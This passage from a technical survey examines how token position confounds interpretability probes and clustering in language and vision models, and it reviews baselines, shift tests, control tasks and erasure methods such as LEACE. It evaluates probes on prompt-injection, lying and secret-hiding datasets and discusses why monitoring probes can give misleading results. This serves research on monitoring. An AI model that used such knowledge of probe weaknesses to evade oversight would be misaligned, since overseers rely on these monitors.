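(The remaining answers in the last two columns fit neither explanation or didn't change.) Zhou's vector shows that order can determine the answer, while the experiment with conflicting cues shows whether order or content prevails. In Gemma, order can redirect the answer more than half the time, but content prevails about twice as often as order when the two disagree. List length may explain part of the difference, and Zhou notes that models also use other mechanisms for long lists.

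### Place and object in the Boxes task

Enouen and Galhotra also measured how well probes can decode position and content from the same activations. Their Boxes prompts contain 20 statements of the form "the hat is in Box C". At each box letter, one linear probe predicts the statement's position in the list, from 1 to 20, and another predicts which of 82 objects is in the box. Chance accuracy is 5% for position and about 1.2% for the object. The objects appear in random positions, so the object probe can't succeed by decoding position.

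The table shows the accuracy of both probes at layer 15 of the three 665-million-parameter models. Enouen and Galhotra tested each model after training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens and again after further training on texts of up to 32,000.

| Encoding | Place, 16K | Object, 16K | Place, 32K | Object, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary, all layers global | 94.8% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Rotary, half the layers local | 91.6% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
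| Rotary in local layers, no encoding in global ones | 82.7% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 99.5% |

Removing the rotary encoding from the global layers makes place harder to decode but leaves the object as easy to decode as before. However, the place probe could be relying on token index instead of the order of the items, because all the statements have the same form, which puts the seventh box letter at roughly the same index in every prompt.

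A probe can also be highly accurate when place usually doesn't determine the answer. In the fully rotary model trained on 16,000 tokens, the answer followed place in only 17.6% of the conflicting-cue tests and followed the object in 56.6%. Although these tests changed the last token of the prompt and the probes read the box letters, the model clearly relies on place much less than the probe's 94.8% accuracy might suggest.

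### Ten clusters for ten injection sites

Clusters that reflect position can also contain information the model needs for its answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled candidate tokens. They added a vector representing a concept to the activation at one candidate, leaving the text unchanged, and asked the model to name the altered candidate or answer "none". Accuracy averaged 54% in Qwen3-4B, 44% in Llama-3.1-8B and 66% in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the candidates. The researchers chose the concepts that were easiest to locate, so accuracy would be lower for most concepts.

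They then averaged activations at the last token of the prompt over different sets of candidate tokens and plotted the results by their principal components. At one layer in each model, the activations split into ten clusters, one for each injection site. The last token has the same index whether the injection is at candidate 2 or candidate 8, so its own position can't explain the clusters. The model must have moved information about the injection site to the last token.

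One or two heads at that layer carry most of this information. When Zou and colleagues redirected these heads' attention to the token just after a different candidate, Qwen named that candidate in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. The models still named the original candidate in 2%, 4% and 28% of trials, respectively. Redirection also worked when the candidates had shuffled labels, so the heads don't depend on a fixed link between position and label. But the candidates always occupy nearly the same places in the prompt, so the experiment can't distinguish their order from their token indices.

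The model can have information about the site without reporting it. Another 32 heads, in earlier layers, influence whether the model names any candidate at all. When the researchers set these heads to their outputs from a run without an injection, the share of trials in which the model answered "none" rose from 38% to 76%, from 25% to 54% and from 24% to 74%, even though the later heads still supplied a site.

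### Decodable but apparently unused

Bracket sequences make it simpler to separate what a probe can read from what a model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models with learned position vectors on strings such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers also probed for depth (the number of open brackets) and for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure.

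The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, and the distance probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distance. Deleting the depth direction from the residual stream didn't reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. Deleting the two main distance directions also had no effect, whereas deleting two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. But blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking attention to a random token lowered it by 1.

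The models may still use depth or distance. When Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. The probes were trained on last-layer activations, after the attention step that finds the bracket. If the other deletions were also made there, they came too late to affect that step. Deleting the direction for the matching bracket itself also did much less damage than blocking attention to it, even though the models certainly need to know which bracket it is.

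The query and key test removed 8 to 32 dimensions from a model with only 64, which might disrupt attention whatever those dimensions contain. Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for this test. So it is still unclear whether the attention step uses depth or distance, though the models' final step doesn't seem to need them.

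## Baselines and data designs that expose a position confound

The easiest way to check for a position confound is to train a classifier on token index and text length alone, which doesn't require a language model, and compare it with the probe on the same test data. If the two do about equally well, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that it detects anything other than position. Other checks change the training data or the model's input to catch different mistakes, though one popular check can't detect a position confound at all.

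### Position-only baselines

Torrielli and colleagues used two such baselines to predict which tokens of a chat transcript would yield a paragraph about a threat. For a token at index $i$ in a transcript of $n$ tokens, let $u=i/(n-1)$, which runs from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. Their position baseline is a logistic regression on

$$u,\quad u^2,\quad u^3,\quad \log(1+n),\quad u\log(1+n).$$

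The powers of $u$ allow for threats that are most common in the middle of a transcript, a pattern that a straight line could not fit. The last term lets the effect of position vary with the transcript's length.

Their structure baseline adds the token's chat role (such as system, user or assistant), its segment (the input, the reply or the template tokens between them), its index within that segment, and whether it is the first token. They trained both baselines on four fifths of the transcripts and tested them on the rest. The table shows the range of AUROCs across models for each dataset.

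| Dataset | Index and length | Structure | Best of 13 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.47–0.58 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Tensor Trust | 0.51–0.55 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.64–0.72 |
| Liars' Bench | 0.48–0.53 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Models hiding a secret word | 0.56–0.73 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.65–0.80 |

A baseline using only index and length did worse than the best signal in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, but the structure baseline usually beat the best signal. A weak position-only baseline therefore doesn't rule out a confound with the layout of the text.

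The baseline must also be flexible enough for the data. A cubic curve can't represent whose turn it is in a debate, because turns alternate, so a baseline for such data needs an input for whether the turn is odd or even. For a sparse autoencoder latent, a similar check is to measure the share of its variance that the position index explains.

A raw comparison with a baseline can hide a real signal or suggest a false one. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests whether sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a sentence, contain the number of separate claims the sentence makes. Token count correlated with this number at 0.81, higher than two of the three probes. But the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 after controlling for token count, so they captured information beyond length. The correlations for rule-based counting methods fell to zero or below. One of these methods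 scored 0.416 on pairs of sentences with exactly the same length, below the chance level of 0.5.

### Adding activations to the baseline

Conditional probing is a stricter comparison that avoids penalising a probe for lacking what the baseline already has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activation. The result is

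$$\text{score}(\text{baseline}+\text{activation})-\text{score}(\text{baseline}).$$

The probe predicted a word's part of speech, and the baseline was the word's own embedding. In the language model ELMo, the simple difference between probe and baseline fell from 0.20 bits at the first layer to 0.16 at the second, while the conditional measure fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. The word itself therefore already supplied about half of the information that seemed to be lost at the second layer.

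To check for a position confound, a researcher can train a baseline on token index and sequence length, then train a second probe on those features plus the activations. If the second probe does no better, there is no evidence that the activations contain anything about the property beyond position. If it does better, the activations contain something else, but this could be another confound missing from the baseline, such as chat role. The improvement also doesn't show what the original probe relied on, because the second probe receives position separately and may weight the activations differently.

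### Matching and randomising position

Researchers can also remove the correlation from the data by choosing examples so that both classes have the same distribution of positions. This is difficult when the classes differ greatly in length. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a small rotary model, that separates reasoning problems from factual questions. He used the activation at the last prompt token, whose position is determined by prompt length. The mathematics problems were so much longer than the trivia questions that prompt length alone separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.994.

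Pairing prompts of nearly identical length left only 20 examples. Nabi then drew on more datasets and balanced the classes within ten-token bins of prompt length, which gave him 400 examples. Length alone still separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.66.

Wide bins leave room for such a remainder. Suppose both classes are equally common in each of $k$ equally full bins. Two random examples share a bin with probability $1/k$, and pairs from different bins are equally likely to favour either class. A score that rises with length can then reach at most

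$$0.5+\frac{0.5}{k}.$$

An AUROC of 0.66 is possible only with three or fewer such bins, so either most of Nabi's prompts fell into very few bins or the balance was imperfect. Narrower bins would help but would discard more data.

The probe's AUROC on the balanced set was 1.00, which length can't explain. But matching position doesn't remove words that give the label away, and a classifier that used only the prompt's vocabulary reached 0.991.

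Researchers can randomise position in constructed texts. Enouen and Galhotra did this by shuffling the objects across the boxes in their lists. Natural texts are harder to rearrange, because a conclusion moved to the opening sentence may no longer be a conclusion. Matched samples of natural text over-represent unusual passages, such as early conclusions.

Reordering can also show how much an activation changes when a word moves. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares activations in Llama-3.2-3B for words with two unrelated meanings. In the middle layers, the median distance between activations for the two meanings was 0.546, while reordering the sentence moved a word's activation by 0.223, so sentence order can't account for the whole distance between meanings. But the comparison is weak evidence about longer texts,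 because reordering a sentence shifts a word by only a few places.

### Comparing tokens within narrow bands

A researcher can control for position without discarding data by computing a probe's score separately within each narrow band of token positions and averaging the results. If an AUROC of 0.9 on all tokens falls to chance (0.5) within bands, position explains the probe's success. Position still varies somewhat within wide bands, and very narrow ones may contain too few examples of one class.

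Torrielli and colleagues compared tokens matched by segment, chat role and position band. Their attention signals correlated strongly with token index, with an average rank correlation of 0.69, but the average AUROC over all 13 signals rose slightly with matching, from 0.591 to 0.602. Some individual results changed much more. For Llama-3.3-70B on Liars' Bench, the best signal, which measures disagreement between attention heads, fell from 0.682 to 0.540. A strong correlation with position therefore doesn't establish that a signal's performance depends on position, so each signal has to be tested.

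Researchers can also shuffle labels within position bands, moving them only between tokens at nearly the same index. The shuffled labels keep their correlation with position but lose their connection with meaning. If a probe does as well on these labels as on the real ones, it needs only position information. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses the same method to control for surface properties, shuffling category labels among vocabulary entries with similar frequency, length and other such properties.

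Shuffling labels across the whole dataset can't reveal a position confound, because it also breaks the link between labels and position. Nabi's probe on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.48, although length predicted the real labels with an AUROC of 0.66.

### Training on one range and testing on another

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on tokens 0 to 299 and tests it on tokens 600 to 899. If the probe depends on a threshold in token index, its accuracy will fall to about 50%. But its AUROC may stay high if suspicious passages come late in both ranges, so the test range should break or reverse the correlation between position and label.

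In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones when detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. New designs handled the longer inputs, but broad generalisation also required varied training data. Token index may not be the cause of these failures, because a long input also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and the relevant passage makes up a smaller share of the input.

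### The shift test

The shift test keeps a passage the same and changes its position. If a probe's score rises as the passage moves later, the probe is tracking position. The procedure depends on how the model encodes position.

In a model with learned position vectors, adding a constant $k$ to every position number changes the model's input without changing the text. A token that used to receive the vector $p_i$ now receives $p_{i+k}$. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, did this with GPT-2, OPT, RoBERTa and one other model family. On a test of whether models prefer grammatical sentences, all but RoBERTa did much worse after a shift. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift.

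A failed shift test is hard to interpret. During training, GPT-2 never saw a text that began at index 100, so a probe may fail because the model itself is processing the text badly. Sinha and colleagues trained models on tasks at one shift and tested them at another, and performance dropped. But performance was also worse than with no shift when training and testing used the same nonzero shift, so part of the problem came from the shifted input rather than the mismatch.

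Leaving the first token at its usual index considerably improved results for masked language models. In GPT-2, it should also preserve the attention sink, which depends on the position vector at index 0. A researcher can then check that the model still predicts well before attributing poor results to the probe.

Adding a constant to every position number cannot reveal a position confound in a rotary model. Attention scores depend on the offsets between tokens, which the shift leaves unchanged, so the first layer's output stays the same, and so does each later layer's. Every probe therefore passes the test, even one that relies only on position. Rotary models get absolute position from the causal mask and the first token, and the shift affects neither.

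In practice, rounding may change the scores slightly. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) shifted the position numbers of 4,096-token texts in Llama 2. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the shift had no effect on attention. With BFloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, attention changed, and the first token accounted for most of the difference. A small change in a probe's score after such a shift could be rounding error, so it shouldn't count as a position effect.

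Moving a passage in a rotary model requires putting real text in front of it, which changes the context as well as the position and may replace the first token. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, found sparse autoencoder latents in Llama-3-8B that fired on "I" at the start of a sentence. When they put "1." before the sentence, the activity moved to the new first token, which showed that the latents were responding to the start of the text rather than to the pronoun.

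A sensible way to test a probe for a position confound is to add several unrelated openings before the same text, varying the length of each. If the probe's score rises with the number of added tokens regardless of their content, position is the likely cause. If the score depends on which opening is used, the probe is responding to context. The test misses probes that track a token's place within its own sentence or message, because adding an opening doesn't change that place.

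### Random tokens and untrained networks

A sequence of random tokens has positions but no topic, greeting or conclusion. A researcher can feed such sequences to the model, apply the trained probe, and plot its score against token position. If the score rises as steeply as it does on real transcripts, the probe is detecting a position signal that doesn't depend on meaning.

A flat line on random tokens is less informative, because random tokens have no sentences or paragraphs, and any position signal that the model derives from those will be missing. Nonsense may also produce unusual activations, and a probe for suspicion could score high throughout because the input is strange, so the slope is more useful than the overall level.

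Repeating the analysis on an untrained network tests whether the result depends on anything the model has learned. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports Zhang and Bowman's finding that probes trained on an untrained model could be highly accurate unless the probes' training set was very small. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states a similar problem for sparse autoencoders in its title.

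If a method works equally well on an untrained network, its success isn't evidence of a learned concept. The method may be detecting position, since Zuo and colleagues found that the causal mask alone makes neighbouring activations similar. A probe can also succeed by memorising the vocabulary, because an untrained network's activations still differ from word to word.

A method that fails on the untrained network could still be tracking position in the trained one. GPT-2 learns its helix during training, and an untrained GPT-2 has random vectors instead. Training could also strengthen a faint position signal in a rotary model.

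### Why control tasks don't detect position

Control tasks are a popular safeguard, and researchers sometimes expect too much of them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe finds linguistic information in the activations or just learns the task from its training data. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They define

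$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate, but their selectivity was very different.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network had enough capacity to memorise most of the random tags, so its accuracy on the real ones says less about ELMo.

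Random tags have no systematic relation to token index, so position doesn't help a probe on the control task. If a probe that uses only position gets 75% accuracy on a balanced two-way task, it will get about 50% with random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is about 25 points, almost the same as the linear part-of-speech probe's.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. That conclusion is too strong when the property correlates with position. A probe that uses only position would also score high on selectivity, because position predicts the property but not the control task's labels.

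Control tasks don't purely measure a probe's capacity either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve them without training, by returning the label each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probed model is untrained, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

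A closer analogue for position would assign each token index a random label and keep it the same in all texts. This test would measure how precisely a probe can read the index. It wouldn't show whether the original probe relied on the index, so comparisons within position bands are more useful.

### An invented audit of a "suspicion" probe

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to detect when a model with rotary position embeddings suspects that another agent is lying. She labels 2,000 tokens from 900-token transcripts, and most of the suspicion comes late in the transcripts.

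| Indices | Neutral tokens | Suspicious tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–299 | 600 | 100 |
| 300–599 | 300 | 300 |
| 600–899 | 100 | 600 |

Suppose the activations have just two relevant coordinates. The position coordinate $p$ averages 0, 3 and 6 in the three bands. The content coordinate $c$ averages 0 for neutral tokens and 0.8 for suspicious ones. Both have independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The best linear readout is then approximately

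$$\text{score}=0.6\,p+0.8\,c.$$

Moving a token one band later raises its score by 1.8, while suspicion raises it by only 0.64. The researcher doesn't know these figures and sees only the results of her checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out transcripts | AUROC 0.86, accuracy 78% |
| Control task with random labels for words | Accuracy 50%, selectivity 28 points |
| Adding 300 to every position number | Scores unchanged |
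| Position-only baseline | AUROC 0.83 |
| Baseline plus activations | AUROC 0.87 |
| Comparing tokens within the same band | AUROC 0.67 |
| Putting unrelated text before early neutral tokens | False alarms rise from 2% to 37% with 300 tokens, and to 93% with 600 |
| Retraining with position matched across classes | AUROC 0.71 |

After the first three checks, she would conclude that her suspicion probe is excellent. The held-out transcripts have the same layout as the training data, the control task has no position shortcut, and the shift leaves a rotary model's activations unchanged.

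The position-only baseline does almost as well as the probe, which is a reason to doubt that the probe detects meaning. But this doesn't show that the probe uses position. Adding the activations to the baseline raises its score from 0.83 to 0.87, so they contain some information beyond position.

Comparing tokens within bands holds position nearly constant, and the probe then turns out to detect suspicion only weakly. The added text shows that, in use, the probe would flag harmless passages simply because they come late in a long conversation.

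Retraining on matched data gives a different direction, with no weight on $p$. Its AUROC is 0.71, which is lower than the original direction's 0.86 overall but higher than its 0.67 within position bands, because the position coordinate no longer adds noise to the score. Putting unrelated text in front of the input doesn't affect the new direction's score. The researcher should discard the original direction and, if vocabulary doesn't explain the 0.71, report that suspicion is weakly decodable.

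## Subtracting or projecting out position, and what that removes

Matching position across classes can leave very few examples, as it did when Nabi paired prompts by length and kept only 20. A researcher can instead keep all the data and remove position from the activations before training a probe or running k-means. The available methods all miss some position information and can delete some content.

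### Three ways to remove position

The simplest method is to average the activations at each index $t$ over many texts and subtract that average $\bar h_t$:

$$h' = h-\bar h_t+\mu.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and indices, so this subtracts Song and Zhong's positional component. In the earlier example with two three-token texts, text A's values of 5, 8 and 11 become 9, 7 and 8, and text B's values of 7, 14 and 15 become 11, 13 and 12. The average at every index is now 10.

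Mean subtraction works for a position curve of any shape, but it needs many texts at every index. If only one text in the dataset reaches index 30,000, its activation there is the mean, so subtraction deletes everything specific to that token.

Regression avoids this by sharing data between indices. The researcher fits each coordinate of the activation as a weighted sum of a few functions of $t$, such as

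$$h\approx b_0+b_1t+b_2t^2+b_3\cos\omega t+b_4\sin\omega t,$$

and keeps what the fit doesn't explain. The result depends on choosing suitable functions. In the three-token example the averages were 6, 11 and 13. A straight line through them predicts 6.5, 10 and 13.5, so regression on $t$ alone leaves position effects of −0.5, 1 and −0.5.

Projection finds the directions from which a linear probe can predict index and removes them. For one direction $u$ of length 1, the cleaned activation is

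$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u.$$

Unlike the other two methods, projection doesn't need the token's index once the researcher has found the direction. But it deletes everything along $u$, including any content. This should remove little of the topic component in GPT-2, where Song and Zhong measured an average cosine similarity of 0.05 between the positional and topic components on web text. The average was 0.19 in Llama 2, so projection may remove more of the topic component there.

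### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that a linear classifier can do no better than giving the same answer every time if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. This holds for all the usual training losses.

Replacing every activation with its class average never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If the class averages are all equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same input every time.

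Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the linear one (with a constant shift allowed) that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the classes, and undoes the rescaling:

$$h'=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu),$$

where $W$ does the rescaling, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ projects onto the correlated directions.

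The rescaling matters when position and content share a coordinate. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $x+z$. The content $x$ is 1 or −1 at random, and the position signal $z$ is −1 for early tokens and 1 for late ones. An ordinary projection removes $z$ completely by setting the second coordinate to zero, which changes the activation by 2 in mean squared distance. LEACE also removes $z$ completely, but it replaces the second coordinate with $x$, predicted from the first, so the change is only 1.

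*LEACE* also links erasure to the other two methods. If each token's index $t$ is known, the smallest edit that removes all correlation with a set of functions of $t$ is to regress the activations on those functions, keep the residual, and add back the overall average. When the functions are separate yes-or-no variables for each index, this regression is the same as mean subtraction.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't always bring AUROC down to 0.5, because AUROC depends on how scores rank. Suppose every early token scores 0, while late tokens score 1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.67.

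### One direction is not enough for a helix

Take a text of 100 tokens whose position component makes one full turn of a helix:

$$p_t=(\cos\omega t,\;\sin\omega t,\;0.01\,t),\qquad \omega=2\pi/100.$$

Without noise, the best linear predictor of $t$ uses only the third coordinate, which is proportional to it. Projecting out that direction leaves a circle:

| Index | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
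|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | −1 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | −1 |

Every index still has its own point on the circle, so a nonlinear probe could recover it exactly. Even a new linear regression would explain 61% of the variance in index, because the second coordinate is mostly positive in the first half of the text and negative in the second.

Repeating the procedure removes the second coordinate too. The first coordinate then has almost no correlation with $t$, since it is high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. The procedure stops there, although a linear probe could still distinguish the middle of the text from the ends.

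LEACE has the same limitation if the label is the number $t$. For numerical labels, its guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error, and the first coordinate again survives. Adding $\cos\omega t$ and $\sin\omega t$ as labels removes all three coordinates of this helix.

Treating each index as a class would cover every shape, but LEACE would then remove all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations and replace each activation with the overall average. GPT-2 small has 1,024 indices, more than it has dimensions, and random sampling errors would make the class averages differ at least slightly in every dimension. To avoid erasing everything, the researcher has to restrict erasure to the strongest position directions. Song and Zhong's estimate suggests there are about 11 in GPT-2.

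Some position information isn't in the averages. If early activations are widely spread and late ones are close together, a nonlinear probe can separate the two groups even when their averages are the same. Mean subtraction would also barely change the position signal in Zuo and colleagues' untrained networks, because the signal's direction differs from text to text.

### The 3% result

Ruscio and colleagues tried projection in Llama-3.2-1B, a rotary model. They fitted the direction in the residual stream that best predicts token index, projected it out, and remeasured how much absolute position leaks into attention scores ($\Delta R^2$). For comparison, they set the outputs of 52 of the model's 512 attention heads to zero.

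| Intervention | Average leakage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0111 | – |
| Project out one position direction | 0.0107 | 3% |
| Zero the 52 heads that attend most to the first token | 0.0102 | 8% |
| Zero 52 random heads | 0.0092 | 17% |

The projection had a smaller effect than zeroing 52 random heads (3% against 17%), but the two interventions differ greatly in size, so this doesn't show that the position direction is unimportant. The projection removes one direction from the stream, while zeroing 52 heads removes everything that a tenth of the heads contribute, including content, and so changes the input to many later layers. Zeroing random heads is a fair comparison for zeroing the 52 heads that attend to the first token, but the projection should be compared with removing a random direction, which Ruscio and colleagues don't report.

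They estimate that only 18% of the leakage in this model comes from the residual stream, so even perfect removal of position there would reduce leakage by about 18%. The estimate is approximate, but 3% looks less negligible against that maximum. Position probably also occupies several directions, and later layers may rebuild what the projection removes, as they did in Mannes and colleagues' vision models.

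Attention therefore doesn't depend heavily on this one direction. The result is weak evidence about whether projection would prevent a probe from relying on position, because a probe uses the cleaned activations directly, before the model can rebuild what was removed.

*LEACE* includes an experiment with a better control, on parts of speech such as noun and verb. Belrose and colleagues erased this information from the input to every layer and, for comparison, removed the same number of random dimensions. They fitted each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones, since those change what later layers receive. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte both without any intervention and with the random removal, but 1.73 with LEACE, so the model clearly relies on part-of-speech information.

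With a cruder projection that ignores correlations between features, the error rose to 3.24, presumably because the projection also deleted other useful information. A similar experiment on position could likewise overestimate how much a model relies on position.

### How subtraction deletes meaning

The main danger of mean subtraction is that the average at an index includes whatever content usually occurs there. Leaving out constants, let an activation be the true position effect plus content, $h=p_t+c$. Then

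$$\bar h_t=p_t+\mathbb{E}[c\mid t],\qquad h-\bar h_t=c-\mathbb{E}[c\mid t],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[c\mid t]$ is the average content at index $t$.

For example, suppose a researcher is looking for suspicion, which adds 4 to one coordinate of the activation. The true effect of position on that coordinate is −1 for early tokens and 1 for late ones. If 10% of early tokens and 60% of late tokens are suspicious, the coordinate averages −0.6 for early tokens and 3.4 for late ones.

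| Token | Activation | True content | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, neutral | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Early, suspicious | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Late, neutral | 1 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Late, suspicious | 5 | 4 | 1.6 |

The true effect of suspicion is 4. If early and late tokens are equally common, suspicious tokens average 5.1 higher than neutral ones in the original activations, because position adds 1.1 to the difference. Subtraction reduces the gap to 2.9, which is 1.1 less than the true effect.

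Position is also still readable among the suspicious tokens, but the order is reversed, so early tokens now have the higher value. Erasure makes the averages for early and late tokens equal over the whole dataset, but not within each label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore treats equality over the whole dataset and equality within each label as separate conditions.

Regression and LEACE delete content in the same way. In the simple activation model used earlier for linear probes, if the label has correlation $\rho$ with token index, regressing the activations on index removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the content part's variance. With $\rho=0.65$, that is 42%.

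SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. This protects useful content when the unwanted property correlates with the task. It is a questionable choice for removing a position confound, since some of the covariance it preserves may be due to position.

A probe's success after mean subtraction is therefore more informative than its failure. If a linear probe trained on the cleaned activations still beats a constant guess, and the averages come from enough texts, activations at the same index must differ on average between labels, which position alone can't cause. If the probe fails, it may have relied on position before the subtraction, or the subtraction may have removed the property the probe was meant to detect.

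### Estimating position on random tokens

One remedy is to estimate the position effect on texts whose content doesn't depend on the index. The researcher feeds the model random tokens, averages the activations at each index, and subtracts those averages from activations on real texts. Shuffling the tokens of real texts works similarly and keeps the usual vocabulary. In the suspicion example, this would give the true position effects of −1 and 1, and subtracting them would recover the content exactly.

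The remedy assumes that position has the same effect on nonsense as on real text. When Song and Zhong fed random tokens to BLOOM, they estimated that the positional component occupied about 10 dimensions, as it does on web text. Low-frequency waves accounted for 95.6% of its structure.

But two curves can have a similar shape and still differ in size or direction, and subtraction only works if the vectors themselves match. If the position effect on random tokens were half as large, −0.5 for early tokens and 0.5 for late ones, late tokens in the suspicion example would still be 1 higher after subtraction than early tokens with the same content.

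This method also leaves in place any position signals the model derives from sentences and paragraphs. One compromise is to use real texts but start each at a random point, which makes openings and middles about equally likely at any index. Even then, a token at index 500 comes after more context than one at index 5, so its activations may carry more information about the topic. It is unclear whether to count that difference as position or content.

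### Denoising image models

Researchers have gone further in removing position from vision transformers than from language models. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) starts from grid-like patterns in vision transformers' outputs. The patterns stayed in the same place across video frames while the scene changed, and similar ones appeared when the input was all zeros. A model trained without position vectors didn't have them.

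Yang and colleagues describe each patch's output as the sum of a content term, a position term and a smaller term for interactions between the two. They separate these terms by taking many crops of one image, resized and sometimes mirrored. A cat's ear might be near the left edge of one crop and in the middle of another. They treat the part of the output that moves with the ear as content and the part that stays at the same place in the frame as position. Because the same content appears at many places, this method avoids much of the over-removal that simple averaging causes.

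Fitting these terms for every image is slow, so they cleaned 10,000 images this way and trained a single transformer block to predict the cleaned outputs from the original ones. They measured how strongly the outputs depend on position, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after separating out the content term.

| Model | Original output | Content term |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| DeiT-III | 0.34 | 0.06 |
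| CLIP | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The remaining dependence isn't necessarily a failure, because sky really does tend to be at the top of photographs.

The trained block also improved performance on practical tasks. When a linear classifier labelled the regions of an image, the overlap with the correct regions rose from 83.6% to 84.8% for DINOv2. Depth estimates improved for most models but became slightly worse for DeiT-III.

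Only part of the benefit comes from removing position. In a nearest-neighbour test on DINOv2, overlap was 65.4% using the original outputs and 70.9% using the full decomposition. Combining the crops without a position term raised overlap to 67.8%, which accounts for 44% of the improvement.

*Franca* (2025) uses repeated projection instead. When its researchers sorted DINOv2's patches into 65,000 clusters, many clusters contained patches from a fixed place in the image, which suggests that location influenced the clustering more than meaning did. They then trained a linear predictor of each patch's row and column, projected out the two directions it used, and repeated both steps with a new predictor until the predictor stopped improving, typically within nine rounds. One round therefore leaves position readable in these models, as it does on the helix. The main comparison adds this procedure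 and training on larger images at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the projection contributes.

In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) estimate position from an image of random noise, much as a language researcher would use random tokens. They pass the noise through DINOv3, find the directions along which its patch features vary most, and project these out of the features of real images. This raised accuracy at matching points between images, such as the left ears of two cats, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on model size and the error allowed. Removing more directions eventually reversed the gains, presumably because the later ones contained more content.

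They use the cleaned features only to compare different images. To group patches within one image, they keep the original features, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, so position is useful evidence.

DINOv3 uses a rotary encoding, which its developers apparently chose partly to keep position out of the features, according to *What DINO saw* (2026). Yet Cuttano and colleagues found a stronger position bias in DINOv3 than in DINOv2, which uses learned position vectors. They suspect the bias comes from a part of DINOv3's training that keeps similarities between patches stable. If so, the type of encoding alone doesn't determine how strong the position signal is.

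Other researchers have reused the noise-image method. *DINO-KNN* (2026) computes the position directions once and applies them to all its datasets, and *Lens* (2026) estimates them from a constant image to search satellite photographs. *What DINO saw* instead replaces the position encoding with one that, like BLOOM's, lowers attention scores as distance increases.

### Cleaning language-model activations

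Language-model researchers rarely remove token index before training a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Wang and colleagues do remove it in their study of reasoning models that continue needlessly. Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component before training sparse autoencoders, but they do so for a different purpose, and token index remains easy to predict afterward.

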